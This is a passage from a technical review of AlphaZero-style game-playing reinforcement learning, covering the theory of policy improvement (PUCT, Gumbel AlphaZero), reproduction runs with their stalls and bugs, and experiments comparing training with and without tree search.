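
The first sum is the expected value of *y* according to the search. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior *P* and *y*. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as *y* takes the probability of any move in the prior towards zero. The weight of the penalty is

*λ* = *c*√*N* / (*K* + *N*)

where *K* is the number of legal moves, *N* the number of simulations and *c* the exploration constant in PUCT. For large *N*, the weight shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, so the prior counts for less as the search gathers evidence.

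With *c* = 1.5 and three moves, *λ* is 0.365 after ten simulations, 0.146 after 100 and 0.053 after 800. After ten simulations, the policy (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) has an expected value of 0.35 but a penalty of 0.45, so it scores lower than the unchanged prior, which has an expected value of 0 and no penalty.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one move to another gains nothing. The derivative of the objective with respect to *y*ₐ, which is *Q*ₐ + *λP*ₐ/*y*ₐ, must therefore equal the same number *α* for every move. Rearranging gives the solution:

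*y*ₐ = *λP*ₐ / (*α* − *Q*ₐ)

*α* has to make the probabilities add up to 1. Their total falls steadily as *α* rises, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. In the example, *α* must lie between 0.51 and 0.76, and repeatedly halving that interval gives 0.568.

| Move | *λP* | *α* − *Q* | Exact solution | Visit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.219 | 0.768 | 0.285 | 0.3 |
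| B | 0.109 | 0.168 | 0.651 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.036 | 0.568 | 0.064 | 0 |

The same derivative explains PUCT. If the visit shares replace *y*, with one extra visit counted for each move so that no share is zero, the derivative becomes the PUCT score, *Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*). Each simulation therefore adds a visit to the move where it raises the objective fastest. Grill and colleagues also prove that the chosen move's share never exceeds its share in the exact solution. In the example, the eleventh simulation goes to B, whose share is 8/13 (0.615) with the extra visits and 0.651 in the exact solution.

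If the exact solution stayed fixed during the search, every visit share would end up within (*K* − 1)/(*K* + *N*) of it. For a chess position with 35 legal moves, this limit is 0.04 after 800 simulations and 0.76 after ten. AlphaZero's visit shares are therefore a good approximation at the search lengths it used in training, but can be a poor one in very short searches.

### Move C and its zero visits

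The exact solution gives C a probability of 0.064, but its visit share is zero. Training on the visit share therefore lowers C's prior even though the search never examined the move, and the lower prior makes later searches take longer to reach it. If training halved C's prior, the search would first reach C after its fortieth simulation instead of on its fifteenth. Root noise can interrupt this cycle, but only by chance. The penalty in Grill and colleagues' objective prevents the cycle, because the penalty would be infinite if a move with a nonzero prior were given zero probability.

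Visit counts have other weaknesses in short searches. With five simulations, each move's share of visits can only be a multiple of 20%. And when a simulation finds a strong continuation, the move's estimated value changes at once, but its visit share may need many more simulations to reflect the change.

Grill and colleagues tested the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the rules, so it can also play Atari video games. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the program learned faster and reached higher final scores with the exact solution when it ran five simulations per move. From about 24 simulations, the two versions performed similarly. Most of the gain at five simulations came from changing the training target rather than how the program searched or chose its moves. The eight repeated runs also agreed more closely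 at low simulation counts, which suggests that a better target can make learning more stable. The team had tuned the settings for the original MuZero, so better tuning cannot explain the gain.

The exact solution still needs a value for C, and the 0 in the example is only AlphaZero's default for an unvisited move.

### Gumbel AlphaZero

Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the search so that it improves the policy with any number of simulations, provided the values are correct. Their version, Gumbel AlphaZero, differs from AlphaZero in which moves it examines at the root, how it divides simulations among them, and the policy target it uses to train the network.

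For each move, the program draws an independent random number *g* from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and adds it to the move's logit. With this distribution, the move with the highest sum is a random draw from the policy, and the *n* moves with the highest sums are a random draw of *n* different moves from the policy. The program evaluates these *n* moves and plays the one with the highest *g* + logit + *σ*(*Q*), where *σ* is any increasing function.

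Without *σ*(*Q*), the program would play the move with the highest *g* + logit. That move is an ordinary draw from the policy, so the program would do exactly as well as the policy on average. For any given set of random numbers, adding *σ*(*Q*) can change the choice only to a move with a larger *σ*(*Q*), which means a higher value. The average result therefore cannot fall.

In the example with values of 0, 0 and 1, two draws without replacement include the good move about 49% of the time. If *σ* gives enough weight to the values, the program plays the good move whenever it draws that move, which raises the expected value from the policy's 0.2 to about 0.49. AlphaZero's root noise can also bring neglected moves into the search, but without the same guarantee, because noise can make a good prior worse.

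When there are more simulations than sampled moves, the program has to divide the simulations among the moves. PUCT derives from a rule for keeping results high over a whole series of choices. At the root, however, only the move finally played matters, so simulating bad moves does no harm if it helps to identify the best one. Gumbel AlphaZero uses sequential halving, which gives every remaining move the same number of simulations, discards the lower-scoring half and repeats. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to chemical engineering, describes a search with 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves. All 16 moves receive 3 simulations each, the best 8 receive another 6 each, the best 4 another 12 each and the last 2 another 28 each.

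Visit counts cannot serve as the training target here because the search may leave most moves unvisited. Instead, the program fills in the missing values by giving each unvisited move the estimated value of the current policy. It then adds *σ*(*Q*) to each move's logit and converts the logits back into probabilities.

In the ten-simulation example, C receives a *Q* of 0 because the policy's value is 0. With *σ*(*Q*) = 2*Q*, multiplying each prior by *e*^(2*Q*) gives 0.402, 0.668 and 0.1. Rescaling these to a total of 1 gives (0.34, 0.57, 0.09), which has a value of 0.16. C's probability falls slightly, but only because of the rescaling. In their Go and chess experiments, Danihelka and colleagues used a much steeper function, which multiplies *Q* by the sum of 50 and the visit count of the most visited move. With that function, nearly all the probability would go to B.

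The proof for this target uses each move's advantage, which is its value minus the value of the policy. The advantages, weighted by the policy's probabilities, add up to zero. Before rescaling, the update raises the probability of visited moves with a positive advantage, lowers that of visited moves with a negative one and leaves unvisited moves unchanged. Neither change can reduce the weighted sum, so the new total is at least zero. This holds whatever the values of the unvisited moves, as long as the values of the visited moves and of the policy are exact. *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) extends the result from one choice to a sequence of choices.

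Danihelka and colleagues compared MuZero with a Gumbel version of it on a 9 × 9 Go board. They trained with 2, 4, 16, 32 or 200 simulations per move and tested every network with 800 simulations against reference opponents. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two, although each result comes from only two runs. In Ms. Pac-Man, with ten runs, MuZero failed with four or fewer simulations and the Gumbel version again learned with two. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions did at least as well as the originals in chess and full-size Go, so the main benefit is for short searches.

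Shorter searches also made each training step faster. When the chips that trained the network were not the bottleneck, steps on the small Go board ran 11.3 times as fast with 16 simulations as with 200, and 24.3 times as fast with four. However, a program that searches less may need more steps to become equally strong.

### Allowing for uncertain values

In a real search, some values are much more reliable than others. Gumbel AlphaZero ignores this difference when it updates the logits, because it multiplies every value by the same number. A move with one visit can therefore gain or lose as much as a move with fifty. Oren and colleagues give each move its own step size. The new policy is proportional to

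*P*ₐ exp(*A*ₐ/*η*ₐ), with *η*ₐ = *β*(*τ*² + *u*ₐ)/*τ*²

Here *A*ₐ is the estimated advantage and *u*ₐ is the variance of its error. The constant *β* controls how close the new policy stays to the old one, and *τ*² is the expected variance of the true advantages. If *u*ₐ equals *τ*², the logit changes half as much as it would if the estimate were exact. In board games, the team estimated the errors from visit counts, so the logits of moves with more visits can change more.

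Oren and colleagues prove that this rule always satisfies their greedification condition. They also prove that repeating it leads to optimal play under strict assumptions: the problem has finitely many positions and a finite length, the program stores a separate entry for each position, and the errors are unbiased and independent and shrink to zero. The proof works backwards from the end, where values are known, to earlier decisions, just as the replies in the small tree settled before the first move did.

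In 9 × 9 Go with 64 simulations per move, training with the new rule produced a player 108 Elo stronger than Gumbel AlphaZero, averaged over five runs. The lead grew to 277 Elo when the network also predicted a value for every move, an addition that weakened ordinary Gumbel AlphaZero. Oren and colleagues had expected this difference because the predictions for single moves are less reliable, and only the new rule gives them less weight as a result.

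Those ratings reflect both better training and better play. To isolate the effect of play, the team gave every type of search the same network and compared them in chess and 9 × 9 Go with 8 to 256 simulations. The new rule with the extra output was strongest throughout. Without that output, the new rule usually matched or beat the ordinary Gumbel rule, but not at 8 and 24 simulations. PUCT came last in almost every comparison.

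The rule treats errors as random, so more visits would average them out. But a network that consistently overrates a type of attack repeats that error across the tree, and extra visits then increase confidence in a wrong value. In maze experiments without a neural network, the rule kept a smaller lead when the team used a rougher evaluation method that introduced bias.

### Why learning might be stable

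Policy improvement explains why a program's strength should rise, but it isn't enough to explain why training is stable. A program can keep improving against its latest opponent and still cycle through the same strategies.

One possible reason that learning stays stable is the penalty for leaving the prior. Researchers often add similar penalties to methods without search, because large policy changes can destabilise learning. But AlphaZero's penalty is weak at the search lengths it uses. With the example's values and 800 simulations, the exact solution is (0.05, 0.94, 0.01), so a single search raises B from 30% to 94%. Danihelka and colleagues weakened the prior's influence much further in 9 × 9 Go by raising the constant of 50 to as much as 50,000, and the results were similar. In the Atari game Beam Rider, where the program cannot see the full state of the game, giving the values too much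 weight harmed performance. The penalty may therefore matter when information is incomplete, but stable learning in Go does not seem to depend on it. Small steps also do not prevent cycles, since a program can move slowly from rock to paper to scissors.

Search might also keep a program from fitting its plans too closely to the current opponent. A program that learns only from results will favour a trap if its opponent keeps falling into it. A search can examine several replies, and finding one good defence is enough to lower the trap's value. But the search uses the same network for both sides, so if the prior gives the best defence almost no probability, the search may miss it just as the opponent does.

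The Gumbel experiments show that the program can learn without examining replies. With two simulations, it evaluates two moves once each and looks at no replies. It still learned reliably in 9 × 9 Go, as measured against opponents from outside its own training.

A third explanation is that search gives a less noisy signal than a win or a loss. A policy-gradient method without search treats even the good moves in a lost game as bad. Suppose two moves in an even position differ in value by 0.1, and every game ends in a win or a loss. Results then have a standard deviation of about 1, and reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.1 takes about 200 games with each move. A search compares both moves in the same position with the same network, so errors that affect both equally cancel out.

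Evidence from a related method supports this. *Policy Gradient with Tree Expansion* (2023) combines policy gradients with a tree of future states and proves that the variance of the gradient falls as the tree gets deeper. In the Atari games tested, the variance was about a thousand times lower than without the tree, and scores were up to five times higher.

Lower noise is also consistent with the results with two simulations, because even a tiny search compares moves within one position. But this explanation covers only the policy head, because the value head still trains on noisy game results. A signal with little noise can also be consistently wrong if the network misjudges a type of position. Boige and colleagues saw stable learning without tree search in two small games, so search is not the only way to make learning stable.

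### From one position to the whole loop

No theorem shows that AlphaZero's full loop converges. The improvement proofs apply to the policy that the search produces, but a neural network must then copy this policy using weights shared across all positions. Correcting the policy in one position can therefore make play worse in another. Oren and colleagues' convergence proof avoids this problem by storing every position separately, which is impossible for chess or Go.

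The proofs also require the current policy's exact values, which AlphaZero never has. Its value head learns from games that slightly older networks played against changing opponents, with root noise and random move choice. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists reliable value estimates as a condition for improvement even with Gumbel search.

Chess and Go have an advantage here because every game ends with a result that involves no estimate. Accurate values could spread backwards from these results, as they do in the convergence proof, but only if self-play keeps reaching the positions that matter and the network stays accurate on them while it trains on others. Experiments are needed to check whether both conditions hold.

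## Training runs: what AlphaZero and its reproductions showed

In DeepMind's training runs, AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman strength in three games. Other groups then rebuilt the training loop from the published descriptions and recorded their stalls and mistakes in more detail than DeepMind had. Each run shows only what happened with one combination of network, search, settings and hardware, and most combinations were tried only once.

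### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice from random weights, the second time with a deeper network.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Positions sampled | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |

Strength rose smoothly throughout the first run, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier researchers had warned about. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours, it played AlphaGo Lee under the same match conditions and won all 100 games. A player with a true win rate of 97% would win all 100 games about once in twenty attempts, so the result suggests a lead of at least about 600 Elo but doesn't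 show how much larger it was.

The program's style changed considerably during training. At 10 hours it preferred a weak corner move. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was one that human professionals also play, and it later switched to a new variation. The program always played against a version of itself, so its opponent's style also changed as the program kept getting stronger.

After the second run, the team held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move.

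| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Searching during play raised the network's rating by 2,130 points. Without search, the network was rated 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which did search. But the network had learned from search throughout its training, so we can't infer from this rating how strong it would have become if trained without search.

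AlphaGo Master had the same network design and training loop as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept handcrafted features and rollouts. It lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Both programs trained with search, so we can learn about the value of human knowledge from the match, but little about the value of search.

### Human games and network design

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves in games from KGS, a Go server. This network was stronger than the self-play program at first, and it remained better at predicting the moves and results of professional games, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

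The human-trained network learned from a fixed set of games, while self-play kept supplying new games by an improving player. A self-play loop without search would also have had that advantage, so the comparison favours self-play over a fixed set of human games but does not isolate the contribution of search.

The AlphaGo Zero team trained four network designs on the same finished games. Residual blocks and a shared body together added roughly 1,200 Elo, even though sharing the body slightly reduced the accuracy of move prediction. That gain is nearly as large as the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero. We can't subtract one figure from the other, because the final version also had a deeper network and trained for much longer. Still, much of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee could have come from the network.

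### AlphaZero in three games

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game and rated it in matches played at one second per move. The opponents were the 2016 version of Stockfish in chess, the 2017 computer shogi champion Elmo, and AlphaGo Lee in Go.

| Game | Program overtaken | Time needed | Training steps needed | Length of full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 | 9 hours |
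| Shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 110,000 | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 74,000 | 13 days |

Learning looks faster when measured in hours than in training steps, because thousands of TPUs were generating games at once. "Rapid" here refers to elapsed time, which a larger cluster can shorten without making learning more efficient.

The AlphaZero paper gives better evidence of stable training than the AlphaGo Zero paper. Silver and colleagues repeated the training and found similar performance in all independent runs. AlphaZero also dropped AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network win 55% of its test games against the current best, so that test is not necessary for stable learning. In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, a lead of about 80 Elo, even though it did not use the board's symmetries.

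Neither paper includes a training run of the same system without search in the loop, so the results show that the whole loop works repeatedly, but not that search is the cause.

### Swings between neighbouring versions

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a reproduction of AlphaZero for Go by a team at Facebook. The team trained a network of 20 residual blocks for 1.5 million steps on 20 million games. They tested it against a fixed opponent, an earlier prototype that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The new network matched the prototype after about a million steps and won 60% of games against it by the end.

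Strength generally rose during training but varied considerably between versions, even against weaker opponents. Lowering the learning rate did not reduce the variation.

The rating method also affected how smooth progress looked. Ratings based only on matches between consecutive versions rose fairly steadily. A second method, Nash averaging, rates each version against a mixture of versions chosen so that no single version can beat the mixture on average. This rating fell between steps 300,000 and 400,000, a loss of skill that the first method did not show. Comparing versions at shorter intervals inflated the Elo scores.

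Minigo, another open Go program, showed similar swings. *Results*, its developers' log of training runs, describes very large differences in strength between successive networks in a 2018 run of 22 million games, and these differences seemed to grow as training continued.

These findings are compatible with DeepMind's smooth curves. If a program's win rate against a fixed opponent alternates between 40% and 60%, its rating changes by about 140 Elo each time. That would be hard to see on a curve that rises by several thousand points, but it matters a great deal when choosing which version to keep.

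### Stalls and sensitive settings

Minigo's fifth run stalled soon after the team cut the learning rate. Performance improved sharply, then fell back almost completely. The value predictions eventually became worse than chance on games held out of training. The team suspected poor shuffling of the data, the learning rate itself, or too few new games between updates, but could not settle on one cause.

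Two later runs had enough hardware to finish in about two weeks each. The first completed 700,000 training steps, as AlphaZero did. Its best network won every game against the professionals who tried it, but that network could not beat the best Leela Zero network of the time that hadn't trained on ELF OpenGo's games. The second run produced stronger networks but also reached a plateau. The team had changed several settings between the runs, so it could not tell which change had helped.

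*Minigo*, the project's later paper, reports that ten days of training on 800 TPUs produced a program that could play evenly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The earlier plateaus were therefore not a limit of the basic method.

Leela Zero reached superhuman strength with computing power donated by volunteers, but it is less useful as an independent test of AlphaZero's training loop. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that Leela Zero trained for several years and at times used games from stronger ELF OpenGo networks, which probably made it learn faster.

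The search settings also affect how well training works. Tian and colleagues compared three values of the exploration constant *c* in PUCT, using a shortened training run for each. A value of 1.5 clearly produced stronger play than 0.5 or 5. If the constant is too low, the search neglects good alternatives, and if it is too high, the search spreads its simulations too widely to look far ahead.

Minigo's developers also pointed out that giving unvisited moves a starting value of 0 would make the policy targets too flat for the losing side and too sharp for the winning side. Suppose every reasonable move leads to a position worth 0.2 to Black. If it is White's turn, visited moves are worth −0.2 to White, so unvisited moves look better and the search tends to try them all. If it is Black's turn, a visited move worth 0.2 looks better than the unvisited ones, and the search tends to stay with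 it.

Training also needs a steady supply of new games. Tian and colleagues generated about 13 games per training step and found that far fewer than 10 harmed learning, probably by causing overfitting. Yet AlphaGo Zero trained successfully with about 7. The safe ratio of games to steps evidently depends on other parts of the system, so a ratio that works for one program may not work for another.

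Braun's chess program also plateaued. Braun recorded 28 ratings over 9.2 hours late in training, and the second half averaged only 3 Elo higher than the first. Braun suggests that a larger network, deeper training searches, less reuse of each position or a larger buffer might help, but has not established which of these factors limited the program.

### Bugs that still allow learning

The first Minigo run, on a 9 × 9 board, improved quickly towards reasonable human play even though its batch normalisation code was entirely wrong. Batch normalisation keeps the network's internal features on a consistent scale, and the developers thought the error had probably slowed learning by a factor of ten. Because the program still improved, they had assumed that the code would also work on the full board.

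ELF OpenGo had a subtler problem with the same layers. During play, these layers use averages collected in training, which often lagged behind the current weights. Tian and colleagues recalculated the averages after every 1,000 training steps, which made performance noticeably better and more consistent.

In another Minigo run, a rewrite of the data-handling code caused the network to train on what was effectively noise. One warning sign was that the network gave very different values to rotated copies of the same position. A feedback loop can make a bug hard to notice because the network may still learn, but much more slowly than it should, or the program may play well for a while using what it learned before training went wrong.

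Braun's second failure study describes a bug that made the network used in self-play differ from the trained one. The program used TensorRT, Nvidia's software for fast network evaluation, and inserted new weights into a prepared template after each block of training. The template contained scaling constants that were equal when TensorRT optimised it. Later training made them unequal, which invalidated some of the optimisations, but TensorRT still reported success.

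On 516 test positions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intended and actual policies was about 1.05. Inserting identical weights twice could change a move's logit by 10 to 15, and a change of 10 multiplies the odds of choosing that move by about 22,000. After Braun corrected the template, the divergence fell to about 0.0012. The system now compares the two networks' predictions before using new weights in self-play.

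### When value targets stop reflecting results

ELF OpenGo, Minigo and Braun's program all had problems with how games ended. Early in ELF OpenGo's training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. This made the stored games less varied and could have reinforced the original mistake. Tian and colleagues restored the balance by sampling equal numbers of Black and White wins.

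Minigo faced the same danger. A pessimistic network resigns early, the game is recorded as a loss in the training data, and the next network becomes more pessimistic. To guard against this, the team disabled resignation in some games. It raised the share of these games from 5% to 20%, then lowered it to 10% because the extra games contained many positions whose outcome was already clear. In a separate test described in *Results*, reversing the result in 5% of training examples dramatically harmed value prediction.

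Braun's first failure study shows how such an error can spread through the loop. An earlier version of the program left the final part of very long games out of its main training data and searched those positions less deeply, to save computation and keep long endings from dominating the data. The network therefore had little chance to learn how to convert a winning endgame, and the shallow searches often failed to find the win.

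More games therefore reached the maximum length without a result. In place of a win, draw or loss, the program used the value from the preceding shallow search and applied it to every recorded position in these games. At the worst stage, 27–32% of games reached the limit, and 36–38% of new training positions received substitute values. These poor values made the network even worse at finishing games, which produced more unfinished games.

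Braun restored the endgame positions to training and ran a full search wherever a game was cut off. The program recovered, but several other settings changed at the same time, including the maximum game length and the resignation rules, so it is unclear how much each repair helped. The episode still suggests that AlphaZero's stability depends partly on real game results, since search did not prevent a damaging cycle when too many training targets came from the program's own estimates.

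### Deciding when to replace the network

Tian and colleagues compared an AlphaGo Zero-style system, which used test matches, with an AlphaZero-style one, which always used the latest network. Each trained a small network for 12 hours, and the AlphaZero-style network won their match 100–0, probably because its system generated far more training data. Dropping the tests and the waiting that came with them raised self-play output more than fivefold on this hardware.

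This does not measure the effect of the 55% test alone, because the AlphaGo Zero-style system's self-play workers also abandoned unfinished games whenever a new network arrived, and its training stopped to wait for more games. DeepMind had run AlphaGo Zero's training, testing and self-play in parallel.

Braun's third failure study describes a case where a test match was needed. The program starts with a small network, which plays quickly, and later replaces it with a larger one trained on the same stored games. Originally, it made the switch when the larger network's training loss looked good enough. But the larger network had received extra training on those games, so its loss was lower partly because it fitted them more closely. The program switched to a network about 270 Elo weaker than the old one, with an expected score of only 17% against it.

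Braun now requires the larger network to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches before it takes over. Routine updates still need no match, which makes sense because they change the current player only slightly, while a separately trained network may play very differently.

### What the network was slow to learn

Tian and colleagues tested whether the network learned endings before openings by measuring how often it agreed with the prototype's moves during training. Agreement improved at almost the same rate for moves 61–120 and 121–180, but lagged somewhat for the first 60, partly because of early overfitting. Accurate values therefore spread backwards from the end of the game less strongly than a simple account of policy iteration suggests. Tian and colleagues think the network quickly learns easy positions at every stage of the game and then improves mainly on harder ones.

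Ladders were among the hard patterns to learn. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones while the other extends it, often across the whole board. The outcome can depend on a single distant stone. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them.

On a set of 100 ladder positions, ELF OpenGo's play improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, worsened each time the rate was cut, and then recovered. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally helped, but mistakes remained. Ladders test lookahead well because their moves are largely forced, but a ladder can be too long for the search to resolve when the network misjudges the positions along the way.

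In the same project, Tian and colleagues accidentally divided the policy part of the loss by 362, so the network learned to predict results much faster than it learned to copy the search. The program still used search to choose its training moves, and it reached roughly the level of a strong amateur, but after that it improved extremely slowly. This suggests that choosing moves by search is not enough in Go, and that the network must also learn the search's policy. However, this was a single run, and the change also altered how the shared layers learned.

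## Controlled experiments: learning with and without search

Three experiments on smaller problems come closest to showing how AlphaZero would train without search. Anthony and colleagues found that a program for the board game Hex learned better from search than from wins and losses alone. A DeepMind team removed search from parts of the training of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, and found that it learned better with search. But when Boige and colleagues replaced the tree search with a one-move lookahead, it produced more accurate values than AlphaZero's.

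### Expert Iteration against a policy gradient

Anthony and colleagues used the board game Hex, on a 9 × 9 board, to compare Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method behind AlphaGo's self-play network. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells. Each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges, and the game cannot end in a draw.

Both methods trained the same policy network from the same starting weights. The starting network had learned to imitate a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move, and it played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. The comparison therefore shows how each method improves a competent player, not how each method trains one from random weights.

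The team averaged results over five training runs, measured compute in network evaluations, and rated the networks playing without search. Expert Iteration reached higher ratings with fewer evaluations. It improved at every iteration and varied little between runs.

Counting only network evaluations understates the compute Expert Iteration used, because its searches also included random rollouts, which use no network. Adding the network had halved the speed of the search, so perhaps half of the search time went on work this count omits. Learning from search beat REINFORCE, but REINFORCE is a simple method that learns only from the noisy results of whole games. Later policy-gradient methods reduce that noise by adding a value network, so a better method without search might have done better.

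The form of the target mattered too. Before the main experiment, the team trained two networks on the same 100,000 searches, one with visit shares as targets and the other with single moves. The network trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo. For comparison, training it on another 300,000 positions added 120 Elo.

Expert Iteration's advantage might have come from looking ahead at all rather than from building a tree. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, tested this by running an AlphaZero-style loop in Hex with three kinds of search. All three used PUCT to choose the first move of each simulation. They differed in how they chose the later moves:

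- MCTS used PUCT for these as well.
- Plain Monte Carlo search drew them from the network's policy, which stayed fixed.
- Policy gradient search also drew them from a policy, but adjusted that policy after the simulations.

The team first compared the searches at play time, giving each the same trained networks and 800 simulations per move. On average, MCTS was about 20 Elo stronger than policy gradient search, which was about 65 Elo stronger than plain Monte Carlo search. These gaps grew in training, because a stronger search trained a stronger network, which then guided the next search. After about two million games, the program trained with policy gradient search beat MoHex 2.0, a strong conventional Hex program, by 375 games to 273. The one trained with plain Monte Carlo search lost to MoHex by 540 games to 108. MCTS produced the strongest network, although a poorly chosen setting weakened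 policy gradient search.

### MuZero with search removed in stages

MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the exact rules. One part of its network turns an observation, such as a board or several video frames, into a list of numbers. A second part predicts how a move changes those numbers and what reward it brings, and a third predicts a policy and a value from the numbers. Training teaches the model to predict only rewards, policies and values, so it doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero.

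Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated three uses of this search: computing policy targets, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves in the final test. They trained MuZero, usually ten times per task, on eight tasks: 9 × 9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, and three tasks controlling simulated bodies. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of full MuZero.

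| Version | Policy targets | Training moves | Test moves | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step lookahead | Network's policy | Network's policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Network's policy | Network's policy | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step lookahead | Full search | Network's policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Network's policy | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

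Search raised the median by 21.8 points when used only to make the targets, by 20 points when used only to choose the training moves, and by 43.6 points when used for both. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, and a statistical test found no interaction between them. Better targets and better training games thus seem to help in different ways. Expert Iteration in Hex had used search only for targets, so it may have missed part of the benefit.

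The medians hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
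| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |

In Go and Sokoban, the tasks most like chess, search helped more by providing targets than by choosing training moves. Search at play time also helped unusually much in Go, where the network trained with search won 40% of its games against Pachi when it played straight from its policy and 72% when it searched. In the other seven tasks, search at play time added only 7.4 percentage points, and Acrobot alone gained a lot.

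These comparisons use a fixed number of training steps, so they don't account for the extra computation that full search needs. The team had also tuned the settings for full MuZero and reused them for the reduced versions, which may have hurt their performance. One-Step still looks one move ahead with a learned model, so the experiment compares different amounts of search rather than search with no search.

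Training with search does not guarantee similar results across repeated runs. Ten runs of full MuZero in Go ended with win rates between 70% and 77%, but in Hero the final scores ranged from 16,105 to 37,181.

MuZero's learned model limits how far these results apply to AlphaZero. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three single-player tasks. Throughout training, agents scored higher with search than with their raw policies alone. But the model's predictions were less accurate for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. When the team removed the policy's guidance and evaluated positions with random rollouts in the model, the search failed completely in two of the three tasks. AlphaZero avoids these prediction errors because it searches with exact rules, so it may gain more from deep search than MuZero does.

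### How far ahead the search has to look

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the tree to one, two, three or five steps while keeping the number of simulations the same, then measured the trained network's strength without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and trees of two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the network worse. Go was again an exception, because deeper trees almost always produced a stronger network (the rank correlation between depth and performance was 0.96).

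In another test, the search used PUCT only near the root and drew later moves from the policy. This had no detectable effect outside Go. In Go, using PUCT deeper in the tree seemed to help, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06 after correction for multiple comparisons). The 2019 Hex experiment compared the same two methods and found that the full tree was clearly better. Board games, where an opponent can refute a plan several moves later, seem to need a more careful search than most of the other tasks.

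### When policy and value disagree

Breadth-first search examines every move at one depth before looking deeper. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with it in trained MuZero agents, in every task except Go. Their version ignored the network's policy and chose the move with the highest value it found. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search. It also collapsed when an exact simulator replaced the learned model, so the value network was probably the cause.

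Sokoban has five possible moves, so five simulations are enough to evaluate each once. Picking the move with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes its largest errors after moves that the policy rarely plays, because training seldom includes the resulting positions.

A rule that picks the move with the highest estimated value is then likely to pick an overestimated one. Suppose the move to which the policy gives the highest probability is worth 0.5, and the network values it correctly. Four other moves are worth 0, but the network's estimate for each is off by 0.8, equally likely to be too high or too low. At least one of the four will look better than the first move 15 times out of 16. MCTS is less exposed to this problem because it concentrates on moves to which the policy gives high probability.

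The same kind of disagreement occurs in AlphaZero, which is given the exact rules. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every position. The program soon played perfectly, yet in some positions its policy chose a winning move while its value predicted a loss. The largest errors were in positions that rarely or never came up in training. AlphaZero's loss function measures the policy's error and the value's error separately, so it does not penalise contradictions between them.

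To find such errors in Connect Four, the team made a trained program play itself 100,000 times, always choosing the move that its search rated lowest. They collected 52,768 endgame positions in which the value network's squared error exceeded 1. The average error among these positions was 2.36, and the maximum possible is 4, which means predicting a certain loss in a won position. The result shows that a program can play well with search while its value network is badly wrong about positions outside normal play. It does not measure accuracy in normal games, because the positions came from deliberately bad play.

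Grupen and colleagues reduced the average error in those positions to 1.29 with two changes to training. The program sometimes chose moves by looking one step ahead with the value network. For each position, it also trained on the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. With these changes, the program also learned Connect Four faster.

### Learning values from one move of lookahead

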